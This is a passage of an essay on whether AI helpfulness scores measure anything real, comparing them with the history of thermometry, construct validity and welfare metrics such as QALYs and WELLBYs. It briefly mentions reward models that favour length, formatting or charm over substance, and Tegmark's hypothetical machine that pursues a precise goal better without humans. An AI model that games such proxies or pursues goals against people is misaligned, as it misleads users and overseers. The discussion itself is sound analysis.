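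The group's own position is also partly practical. They say the assumption that rational people would eventually agree is like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without contradiction to get the geometry of a curved surface. They choose to treat disagreement as permanent because they think it better to ask how people can live together. That may be a good policy for institutions, which can't wait for everyone to agree, but it is no reason to think that nobody is wrong.

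### The argument from history

The French categories could describe real workshops even though they changed repeatedly. Grouping workshops by material and grouping them by use answer different questions, and each question has its own right answer. If a clerk grouping by material counts 40 leather workshops in a town that has 50, the count is wrong, and redefining the categories later won't correct it. Physical measurement also involves conventions, such as the choice of a temperature scale, but that doesn't make every reading a matter of agreement.

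Reynaud's circle is harder to dismiss, since a survey built on an agreement's categories may be unable to provide evidence against them. People can get out of such a circle, though. In 1982 François Eymard-Duvernay published a study of French watchmaking that combined employment statistics, company balance sheets and visits to firms. The firms differed so much in organisation and product quality that, as Desrosières reports, the notion of an industrial branch became uncertain.

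A whole statistical office had adopted a category that turned out to be poor at grouping similar firms, as the statisticians found by looking at watchmakers. A constructivist can fairly reply that this finding didn't prove the category false and matters only to people who want to group similar firms. But given that purpose, the statisticians had all been mistaken about how well their category served it.

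The same remedy is available for AI. Testing a model only against its developer's written principles is circular. Collecting evidence that the principles didn't shape, such as what users report a month later, avoids this problem.

### Which scores pass

Whether a score passes or fails depends on how its makers defined the word. The definitions below are examples, and a group could choose others.

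| Score | What the group has fixed it to mean | What could show everyone wrong about a case |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of a reply | People in the community respond to it as polite | Nothing beyond those responses |
| Compliance with a written policy | The reply follows the text of the policy | A closer reading of the policy and the reply |
| Helpfulness of sleep advice | Self-rated insomnia falls within six weeks | Users' later reports |
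| Safety of sleep advice | Drivers who follow it have no more accidents than they otherwise would | Accident data with a suitable comparison group |
| Overall merit of sleep advice | A weighted sum of better sleep, convenience and independence | Evidence about each part, but not about the weights |

Politeness is a matter of agreement even when everyone misjudges what others want. Leibo and colleagues describe populations in which many people privately dislike a norm but keep quiet because they think the consequences of objecting would be too serious. Each of them may be wrong about the others' wishes, but the norm exists for as long as they enforce it, and breaking it is still inappropriate.

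The sleep scores pass because outcomes can check them. If five medical students all call a piece of advice safe, accidents can show that all five were wrong if they meant that it wouldn't cause accidents, but not if they meant only that it matches a guideline. Either meaning could produce the same near-perfect average.

Many of the scores that developers have trained on can't be tested against outcomes, because nobody defined the term being scored. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so the workers' verdicts may have rested on different meanings. Each worker could be wrong by her own standard, but the score built from all their choices has no agreed meaning that an outcome could contradict. The strong thesis is most plausible for a score like this, because its makers didn't specify what it measured, though they could have.

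### How constructivists can answer

One answer is that the agreement lies in deciding what the term means. Somebody had to decide that falling insomnia scores count as help, and the later reports can't show that this was the right thing to count. That is true, and it moves the dispute back to which outcomes to choose. But anyone who gives this answer also gives up the stronger claim that the scores themselves are agreements, because they accept that facts decide each case once the outcomes are chosen.

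Leibo and colleagues could give a more radical answer, that the facts depend on agreement too. On this view, accident records count as evidence only for communities whose epistemic norms accept them. But needing norms to find something out doesn't mean that those norms make it true. A town needs rules for counting its road deaths, for example, but the same people would have died whatever rules it used.

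The group's own evidence makes this answer harder to defend. To show that cultures need not progress by rational debate, Leibo and colleagues cite research on causal opacity, in which people rely on inherited practices without understanding why they work. A cook may soak a poisonous root because her grandmother did. The example makes sense only if soaking removes the poison regardless of what anyone believes. If the villagers switched to a quicker recipe that left the poison in, they would fall ill even if they had all agreed that the food was safe.

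Leibo and colleagues could appeal to usefulness instead. In their 2024 paper, they hold that a theory can be judged only by how useful it is, and that a community with a goal can grade its norms by how well they serve it. Their example is forecasting, where certain habits improve accuracy. But suppose every member of a forecasting club admires a method that gives events an 80% chance, and only 55 of the next 100 such events happen. The members agreed on the goal and the method, but they were all wrong that the method served the goal. Judging norms by their usefulness therefore relies on facts that don't depend on agreement, which the strong thesis was meant to do without.

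Constructivists have a stronger argument when they point out that groups revise their terms. If an assistant's users reported better sleep but crashed their cars more often, its developers would probably stop calling the advice helpful, however they had defined the word. They would still settle the new definition by agreement, but they would be changing it because of the crashes. If "helpful" had only ever meant what they agreed to count, the crashes would have given them no reason to change it.

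## Is measuring temperature any different from measuring helpfulness?

A thermometer's reading, unlike a star rating, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Even so, from about 1600 to the 1840s, investigators struggled to say which thermometers were right, because they seemed to have nothing to check a reading against except other readings. Constructivists see a similar difficulty in measuring helpfulness.

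### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, and its user infers the temperature from that height using a rule that links the two. Testing the rule requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer that already works. Philosophers call this circularity the coordination problem.

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, course notes on the 2004 book of that name by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, gives figures that show why the problem mattered. If makers mark every thermometer 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between evenly, the thermometers agree at those two points but not between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26.

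The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly with temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he held that "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard liquid. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman went further and argued that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it. Temperature measured with mercury and temperature measured with alcohol would then be separate quantities, and a reading of one could not show that a reading of the other was wrong. Helpfulness measured by raters and helpfulness measured with sleep diaries would also be separate quantities. Realists reply that Bridgman's view makes it hard to explain what scientists mean by measurement error, or why they work to reduce it.

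### How the fixed points became fixed

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard. Investigators wanted fixed points, meaning things that are always at the same temperature, and they proposed the most severe winter cold, melting butter, deep caves and the heat of blood. But they needed a thermometer to confirm that caves stay at one temperature.

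According to Chang, people first judged temperature by touch. They could roughly tell hot from cold, and a thermoscope, a device that shows which of two things is hotter without giving a number, matched their sensations often enough for them to trust it somewhat. They could then use it to correct those sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, one hand feels cool and the other warm, while the thermoscope shows a single level. Thermoscopes also helped people identify events steady enough to serve as fixed points, and these made numerical scales possible. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on the one before it and also corrects it.

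Using boiling water as a reference point for thermometers took a great deal of correction. When the Royal Society of London appointed a committee on the problem in 1776, even the best thermometers' readings for boiling water differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The committee recommended a standard air pressure and told users to put the whole thermometer in the boiling water or its steam. Jean-André De Luc, a member of the committee, had already found a worse problem. He spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, and the water then didn't boil until it reached 112.2°C.

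The temperature of steam turned out to be steadier than that of boiling water. In 1842 François Marcet heated water past 105°C and found that its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. According to the NYU notes, even this steadiness depended partly on luck. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual condensing point without condensing if the air contains no dust, but ordinary air nearly always contains enough dust to prevent this. People chose steam as a standard, but they had to discover how steady it was and under what conditions.

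### Regnault's test

Fixed points define the two ends of a temperature scale but not the degrees between them. De Luc tried to find the midpoint by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which should have read 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. He favoured mercury because its reading of 38.6 was closer than alcohol's 33.7 or water's 19.2. But his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. In 1808 the chemist John Dalton objected that such mixtures were of little use until somebody had established whether that was true.

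In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that required almost no theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another in the same conditions, as they must if that type gives the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of crystal read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C. But two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

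Regnault's test assumes only that a thing has one temperature at a time. It can expose a bad type of thermometer, but a type that passes may still be wrong. Regnault also tried a different gas, and by 320°C its readings had diverged from those of air by almost 3 degrees. If several types had each been perfectly consistent but disagreed with one another, he could not have used the test to choose between them.

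Agreement between different methods of measuring temperature is stronger evidence than agreement between thermometers of the same type, as a dispute about very high temperatures shows. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang thinks each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other" (quoted in the NYU notes). Because the methods relied on different physical processes, a single fault was less likely to affect all of them. Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence because, like thermometers from one workshop, they are more likely to share a fault.

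### What physicists agree on and what they find out

Measuring temperature will always rely partly on human agreement. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit depends on "consensus among humans rather than facts about nature" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Measurement in Science*). The Celsius scale also has an arbitrary zero, but it still measures temperature, so a reward model's scores may measure something even though they have no natural zero.

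Even the kelvin, the scientific unit of temperature, rests on a number that physicists agreed to fix. Since 2019, the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, has been defined as exactly 1.380649 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Physicists had to choose this value carefully to keep the kelvin the same size as under the old definition, which set the temperature where ice, water and vapour exist together at 273.16 kelvins. Pitre, Plimmer and colleagues (2019), in *Determinations of the Boltzmann constant*, report that the responsible committee required results from at least two different methods, each with an uncertainty below three parts in a million. *Focus on the Boltzmann Constant*, an overview of this work, explains that any single method might contain an error nobody had noticed.

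One method uses the speed of sound and another the faint electrical noise in a conductor. For a gas such as helium at very low pressure, the speed of sound *c* depends on the temperature *T* as follows:

$$c^2 = \frac{5}{3}\,\frac{RT}{M}$$

Here *R* is a constant (8.314 in standard units) and *M* is the mass of a mole of the gas, about 0.004 kilograms for helium. At 273.16 kelvins the formula gives about 972 metres per second, and warming the gas by one degree adds about 1.8. Someone with only a thermometer can therefore predict the speed of sound measured with a microphone in a vessel of helium. The prediction could be wrong, and a committee could not make it right by agreeing on it.

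Temperature differs from a pure convention because independent instruments converge on the same values and because it appears in laws that predict results beyond those used to build the instruments. Realists say the instruments converge because they respond to the same facts.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have no equation like the one for helium, but they have long faced the same circularity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, start with the simpler case, in which the investigator has an independent measure of what the test should predict. For example, an investigator can correlate job applicants' test scores with their later sales. Anxiety and intelligence have no independent measure that everyone accepts. For these, psychologists rely on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure, and they judge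 it by whether the scores behave as scores for that concept should.

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that an account of validity must also cover the values a score implies and the social consequences of using it. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds a narrower view, that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the readings.

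Under Borsboom's definition, the attribute being measured must cause the score. A rater judges a reply's helpfulness before the outcome occurs, so the outcome can't have caused the rating. The definition can still apply if helpfulness is a tendency, like the solubility of sugar. Sugar is soluble before anyone drops it in tea, and a reply can be likely to improve a user's sleep before he tries its advice. In a valid measurement, that tendency would affect the score, and later outcomes would be evidence of it.

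### Four levels between a word and a number

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply this tradition to AI, adapting a framework from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. Instruments are the procedures for observing those things, such as guidelines for annotators, and measurements are the results. The table compares the paper's main example, text that demeans social groups, with temperature and the sleep advice from earlier, using illustrative numbers.

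| Level | Temperature | Demeaning text | Helpfulness of sleep advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All that people mean by hot and cold | All that people mean by demeaning | All that people mean by helpful |
| Systematized concept | Temperature in kelvins | Number of listed patterns, such as equating a group with an animal | Fall in insomnia severity over six weeks |
| Instruments | Air thermometer, speed of sound in helium | Trained annotators with guidelines | Questionnaire sent to users |
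| Measurement | 293 kelvins | Three patterns in one reply | An average fall of six points |

People can dispute the move from the first level to the second without knowing anything about the instruments. In the paper's example, disabled people might object that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". Agreement matters most at this step. Errors at the later steps are ordinary ones, such as a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total.

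Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. Anthropic did this when it collected its first helpfulness data, because it gave crowdworkers no fixed definition of helpfulness. When two crowdworkers disagreed, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or they were using different definitions.

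Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, often have the same weakness. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the review gives harmlessness as an example. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (a kappa of 0.52).

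### Do different instruments agree about helpfulness?

Convergent validity is psychologists' term for agreement between different measures of the same concept. Human raters and judge models all judge the text, so their agreement is more like Regnault's comparison of thermometers of the same type than like checking a thermometer against the speed of sound. A more independent measure would start from what happened to the user.

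Studies that use several instruments sometimes get conflicting results. HealthGuru's users reported better sleep while their rings' sleep score showed no clear change, and in the insomnia therapy trial self-rated severity improved while the tracker recorded less sleep. These conflicts don't show that either instrument is bad, because Wallach and colleagues point out that when two instruments rest on different definitions, a mismatch may come from the definitions or from the instruments. Insomnia severity and minutes asleep are different things, as temperature and pressure are.

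A fair test would first fix one definition of helpfulness. If helpful sleep advice means advice that lowers insomnia severity, the researchers could compare users' questionnaires with interviews by clinicians who don't know which advice each user received. If the two agreed, the researchers could use them to check the reward model's score.

### Does the score predict anything later?

Anthropic's reward model predicted raters' choices well, but this was predicting one judgment from many others. Predictive validity requires a link to something outside the score, such as whether a user with insomnia still has trouble sleeping six weeks later.

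Comparing scores with later sleep could mislead. People with mild insomnia may describe their problem more clearly, get higher-scoring replies as a result, and recover anyway. A sounder design would write a high-scoring and a low-scoring reply for each user and randomly choose which one to send. If both groups then slept equally well, the score would not be a valid measure of help with sleep, even if many raters endorsed it. If the high-scoring group slept clearly better, that would support using the score for sleep advice but would provide little evidence about legal advice. Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers must test validity again in each new setting.

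### Is it only measuring length or charm?

A score should also differ from measures of other things, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. Helpfulness scores may fail this test, since raters have sometimes preferred wrong answers to short ones, and formatting has affected some reward models' scores.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found a similar problem with ability scores. Researchers had used statistical methods from intelligence testing to extract general abilities from many benchmark results, but the main "ability" was often a proxy for model size. Scores were correlated across benchmarks largely because bigger models do better on most of them. Kearns's own statistical model allows for measurement error and treats size as influencing abilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores. Its estimates fitted the data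 better than the older ability models did, and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than methods based on size trends.

Developers could treat length in a similar way. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a reply wins depends on the difference between two scores. One can split that difference into quality *q* and length *L*:

$$r_1 - r_0 = (q_1 - q_0) + \beta\,(L_1 - L_0)$$

Suppose β is 0.5 for every 100 words. A reply that is 200 words longer but no better would score 1 point higher and win about 73% of the time. Researchers can't estimate β from ordinary comparisons alone, because a longer reply may also contain better advice. They would need pairs that differ only in length, such as the same advice with and without padding. Some relationship between helpfulness and length should still remain, since some questions need long answers.

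Charm is harder to separate from helpfulness because it can't be measured by counting words. Researchers could have a judge model rate replies for helpfulness and pleasantness, and later ask the users how much the advice had helped. If the judge's helpfulness ratings correlated more strongly with its pleasantness ratings than with the users' reports, the helpfulness ratings would mostly reflect a general good impression.

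### One quantity or several?

The philosopher Brian Ellis proposed that two independent procedures measure the same quantity if they always put things in the same order. Temperature does well by this standard, but helpfulness in general probably doesn't, because different measures of it may rank the same replies differently. One reply may give a user the most sleep, another may take the least effort to follow, and a third may leave him best able to manage without the assistant.

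According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt consider some concepts, such as poverty and social exclusion, too varied to measure on a single scale. They recommend several measures, chosen to suit the purpose. If helpfulness is such a concept, no instrument will ever measure it on a single scale, as the air thermometer did for temperature. But a household's income and the number of people in each bedroom are still matters of fact, even if no formula combines them into a single level of poverty. The same could hold for the sleep a user gains and the effort it takes him.

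## Which measures of welfare could helpfulness refer to?

An extra hour of sleep helps a user only if it makes his life go better. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues defined helpfulness in terms of people's best interests, but they didn't say what those interests are. Philosophers have given three main answers to that question, and an assistant would have a different aim under each.

### Three theories of well-being

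In philosophy, well-being is whatever is good for a person in itself and not just as a means to something else. Money isn't part of it, because money is good only for what it buys. Health may be part of it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that health is hardly all that matters. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

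Hedonism is the view that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who defended it, judged an experience by its duration and intensity. On this view, a helpful assistant would leave the sleepless user with fewer miserable hours at night and more pleasant ones by day. But by Bentham's measure, an oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than a fulfilled human being if it lived long enough. Many people also say they would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them pleasant experiences they mistook for real ones. A chatbot that convinced a lonely man he had thousands of admirers would raise the same worry.

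Desire theories hold that well-being is getting what you want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls this perhaps the most popular theory, and quotes two earlier writers who describe it as dominant among economists and philosophers. On this view, a helpful assistant would bring about what the user wants, such as a full night's sleep, whether or not it also cheered him up. The philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that well-being depends on what genuinely attracts a person, not on what he is merely disposed to do. A man who scrolls through his phone until two in the morning may feel no such attraction, so a company's record of his clicks would be poor evidence of his welfare. A common objection is that people often get what they wanted and are disappointed.

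Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. An assistant might then help by teaching a user to manage their own sleep, even if they would rather be told what to do. Critics object that such a list could count something as good for a person even though it does not appeal to them at all. It is also unclear how to compare the items. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that any theory will explain this, because so much depends on context.

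The three kinds of theory often favour the same advice. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm, describes a virtuous cycle in which good character helps people reach meaningful goals, which brings them satisfaction and happiness. But the theories can conflict. Suppose a violinist sleeps badly in the month before an audition because she practises until midnight. She is miserable, but she wants to keep practising and is playing better than ever. A hedonist would probably want the assistant to persuade her to stop earlier, unless the audition was likely to bring enough happiness later, while a desire theorist would want it to help her practise.

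On all three views, raters who have read only a reply can be wrong about whether it helps, because they may misjudge how the user will feel, whether he will get what he wants, or whether he will stay healthy. This is true even on desire theories, which make well-being depend on the user's attitudes rather than the raters'.

### Survival and physiological readings

The most physical measure of welfare is whether a person is alive. Statisticians calculate death rates by dividing the number of deaths by the number of people and years observed, which takes very little judgement. Kevin Lang, an economist at Boston University, thinks governments that look beyond economic output should focus on indicators such as suicide, longevity and illness, according to Medical Xpress (2019).

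Deaths are too rare, though, to show whether most advice helps. Suppose 10,000 people used a sleep assistant for six months, in a population where one person in a thousand dies each year. About five of them would die, but chance would often raise or lower that number by two, so we couldn't tell whether the advice had saved a life. Survival figures also don't measure how well people's lives are going.

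Physiological readings, such as blood pressure or brain waves during sleep, change sooner. But researchers still have to show that a reading reflects welfare. In the insomnia therapy trial by Cudney and colleagues, wrist trackers recorded less sleep while the patients' insomnia improved. Most of what people ask an assistant for, such as help with a tax form, doesn't change any reading in a useful way.

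A brain scan or blood test for happiness would not avoid this problem, at least at first, because it could be no more trustworthy than people's own reports of happiness. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) point out in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* that researchers who look for happiness in the brain or bloodstream must begin by assuming that those reports mean something.

### Quality-adjusted life-years

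Health economists combine length of life with quality of health in the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. Each state of health gets a weight *q*, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The number of QALYs is the weight multiplied by the time *t* spent in that state, added up over a person's life:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i q_i\, t_i$$

Suppose advice about insomnia raises a user's quality-of-life weight from 0.85 to 0.90 for half a year, after which he would have recovered anyway. He gains 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 QALYs, or about nine days in full health.

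Usually, patients describe their health in a short questionnaire, and the weights come from a separate survey in which members of the public judge how bad each health state would be. For example, someone who considers ten years in a state as good as eight years in full health gives that state a weight of 0.8. The duration is a physical quantity and the questionnaire is a self-report, but many of the people who set the weights have never lived in the states they are valuing, like raters who judge sleep advice they haven't tried.

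A QALY can also leave out the benefit the user wanted. EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, but not sleep. Better sleep would count only if it affected one of these. The same is true of goods outside health, such as friendship or finishing a degree. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* describes QALYs as roughly a measure of how healthy someone is, and says people frequently use them as an indicator of welfare.

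### Reports of mood

Researchers can also ask people how they feel at the time. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments to rate how they feel, perhaps from 0 for very bad to 10 for very good. Six prompts a day for a week give 42 answers, which researchers average. This comes close to Bentham's measure because each number gives the intensity of a feeling, and long-lasting feelings appear in more answers. It also doesn't rely on people's memory of how they felt last month.

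The method works poorly for insomnia, because a prompt at three in the morning would wake anyone who was asleep. Researchers could ask at breakfast instead, but they would then be relying on memory again. Mood reports also suit hedonism better than the other theories. The violinist's month would be one of the worst of her year by this measure, even if she got what she wanted most and played better than she ever had.

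### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Life satisfaction surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 to 10. Britain's Treasury uses this scale in its guidance on judging public spending. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines one WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life-year, as a change of one point on this scale for one person for one year.

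If better sleep raises the user's life satisfaction by 0.3 points for half a year, he gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 WELLBYs. This number is six times the gain of 0.025 QALYs, but the two can't be usefully compared, because one point covers the whole distance from death to full health on the QALY scale and only a tenth of the satisfaction scale.

The Treasury also puts a price on the WELLBY so that officials can compare benefits with costs. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives a recommended value of £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The user's improvement would then be worth £1,950, with a range of £1,500 to £2,400. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* sets the lower end to be as consistent as possible with the government's existing value for a QALY, and bases the upper end on estimates of what people would pay for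 greater life satisfaction.

Life satisfaction covers anything a person cares about, including work, family and money, but this breadth makes it hard to detect the effect of a single piece of advice. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. People may also get used to bad circumstances and report being satisfied with them.

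It is also unclear which theory of well-being the question belongs to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychologists assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it, and this view is a kind of hedonism. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues instead that anyone who judges well-being by life satisfaction holds a type of desire theory, one about what people want for their lives as a whole. The paper also calls such theories implausible. On an objective list theory, a person could be satisfied with his life and still lack much of what is good for him.

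Adding up WELLBYs also assumes that every person and every point on the scale counts equally, as the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* explains. An assistant that moves a desperate user from 2 to 3 then does as much good as one that moves a contented user from 8 to 9. Treating these gains as equal is partly a moral view about whom to help, but it also assumes that both steps are the same increase in wellbeing.

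### Can people's scores be compared?

People answering a satisfaction question turn a feeling into a number, and researchers call the rule they use a reporting function. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, scores are fully comparable only if everyone gives the points the same meaning and the function is linear, so that each extra point stands for an equal change in feeling.

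Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that surveys can't even show which of two groups is happier on average without strong assumptions. For example, if half the people who tried one piece of advice say they are "not too happy" and half say "very happy", while everyone who tried another says "pretty happy", the answers alone don't show which group is happier on average.

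| Happiness that each answer stands for (not too, pretty, very) | Average of the divided group | Average of the "pretty happy" group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 |

Each row keeps the three answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the answers alone which row is right. People who give the same answer may also differ. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that a single category is very broad and that such studies can't measure differences in intensity within it.

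Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. But Bond and Lang show that this method can't settle the ranking unless both curves have exactly the same spread. If the spreads differ, stretching one end of the scale, which makes the curves lopsided, can reverse the ranking. They reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they consider plausible. One case was Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that offered randomly chosen families vouchers to leave poor neighbourhoods. They found that whether it increased happiness depended on the shape of the curve, so assigning people at random doesn't remove the problem. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that everyone converts happiness into a survey answer in the same way.

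Kaiser and Oswald agree that feelings have no units and call the numbers people use to rate them "made-up", but they asked whether those numbers predict what people do. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia over periods of 20 to 34 years. For each country, they tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital, respectively, the next year.

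In 9 of the 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. Many of the margins were small. For Germans moving house, the model with satisfaction explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other facts explained 8.9%. The gap was much larger for British job changes, at 4.4% against 2.0%. The other facts predicted better for Australians moving house and for hospital visits in Britain and Australia. This is good evidence that the satisfaction answers carry information, since random numbers wouldn't predict who was about to leave a job.

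They do much less to meet Bond and Lang's objection, because the more rigorous analysis by Kaiser and Oswald compares each person with herself. It tests whether she is more likely to leave after a year in which she was less satisfied than usual, and that test could work even if her 6 meant the same as someone else's 8.

Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving fell in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rose. This would mean that the points on the satisfaction scale are evenly spaced only if equal changes in feeling produce equal changes in the chance of leaving, which nobody has established. Dalton made the same kind of objection to De Luc's thermometer test. A satisfaction score is therefore better evidence that a user's life has improved than that one user gained more than another.

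### Applying welfare measures to AI

Medical Xpress quotes Bond as saying that considering many things is better than relying on a single score, although people find a single score "seductive". The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' 2020 standard for assessing how AI affects well-being, IEEE 7010, uses many measures. In their paper *IEEE 7010*, Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped write the standard, describe how it works.

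The standard divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (mood), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, mental well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. A company first considers whom its product might affect, and interviews users and others. It then chooses indicators from existing well-being research and displays them on a dashboard, recording the source of each one and the reason for choosing it. Before people start using the product, the company collects data on them and on a statistically similar group. It measures again later, uses the results to improve the product, and repeats the process.

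The makers of a sleep assistant could learn something about outcomes by measuring insomnia severity for health, daily mood for affect, the 0-to-10 question for life satisfaction, and days of work missed.

Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to link a change in someone's life to one product. A user may sleep better because he has changed jobs, and people who choose to use a sleep assistant may differ from those who don't, even if the two groups look similar in the data. Researchers designed some of the indicators for whole countries. The standard lets companies adapt these to smaller groups, but evidence that the original indicator was valid may not apply to the adapted version. A company could also choose indicators on which it expects to do well.

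IEEE 7010 is voluntary and officially a "recommended practice", so it contains recommendations rather than requirements, even for companies that follow it. It also lets companies decide how to respond to their results. When Schiff and colleagues wrote, there were no examples of its use.

*Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) proposes building well-being directly into an AI system's reward. The system would weigh a user's different concerns, favour experiences with lasting benefits, and avoid sacrificing long-term well-being for immediate gratification. The paper suggests that pleasure and fulfilment may be aspects of a single state of well-being. If they are, one reward could cover both, but its designers would still have to decide how much the violinist's misery counts against her progress.

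### Defining the target in physical terms

Most of these measures rely at least partly on what people say about themselves. Some writers have considered whether physics could define an AI's goal without such reports. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a superintelligent machine whose makers tell it to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it might encourage compassion and churchgoing, but if it discovered that there are no souls, its goal would no longer mean anything. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

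Tegmark concludes that a goal we can currently program is sure to stay well defined only if it is expressed purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. But he finds no goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. Maximising entropy, which is roughly disorder, would eventually leave everything uniform and unchanging. A machine could instead maximise the share of matter that makes up one kind of organism, but physics gives no reason to prefer human beings to bacteria. Maximising the amount of consciousness, which seems more promising, would still favour ten billion people in unbearable pain over nine billion happy ones. Tegmark also warns that a machine with a precise physical goal could probably achieve it better without us.

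Tegmark's demand matters much less for an assistant. He accepts that tasks such as winning at chess or driving to an address have clear goals, because their context and duration are limited. Improving someone's sleep over the next six months is closer to these tasks than to arranging the universe, because it is also limited in context and duration.

A word can also refer to something real without a definition in terms of particles. No doctor could list every arrangement of particles that counts as a heart attack, but doctors can still be right or wrong about whether a patient has had one. A word can turn out to refer to nothing, as in the story about souls, but "happy" would have that problem only if nobody felt anything.

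Mike Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), has proposed something closer to a physical definition of pleasure. In QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, he conjectures that a mathematical object describes each moment of experience, and that the object's symmetry determines exactly how pleasant the moment is. His evidence is mostly suggestive. For example, he notes that pleasant music tends to have an elegant structure when represented geometrically, and that people use "dissonance" almost as a synonym for pain.

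Johnson (2015), in *How understanding valence could help make future AIs*, argues that an exact definition of pleasure could make it much simpler to specify what an AI should maximise. More modestly, he also suggests using the definition to check an AI's plans. A plan that would greatly reduce the pattern that corresponds to pleasure is probably bad, even if people also value other things.

*A review of Principia Qualia* objects that Johnson's 2016 book on the theory skips most of the steps between physics and experience. A full account would have to connect physics to chemistry, brain activity and psychology before it reached what someone feels. Without those steps, people might use physical symmetry in place of the symmetry of an experience, and a uniform rock would then count as happy. The reviewer also thinks symmetry would be a bad thing to maximise, because interesting experiences tend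 to be complex. Johnson himself observes that, according to one prominent mathematical theory of consciousness, maximising symmetry would make consciousness fall rapidly. Even if the conjecture were true, it would define well-being only for hedonists.

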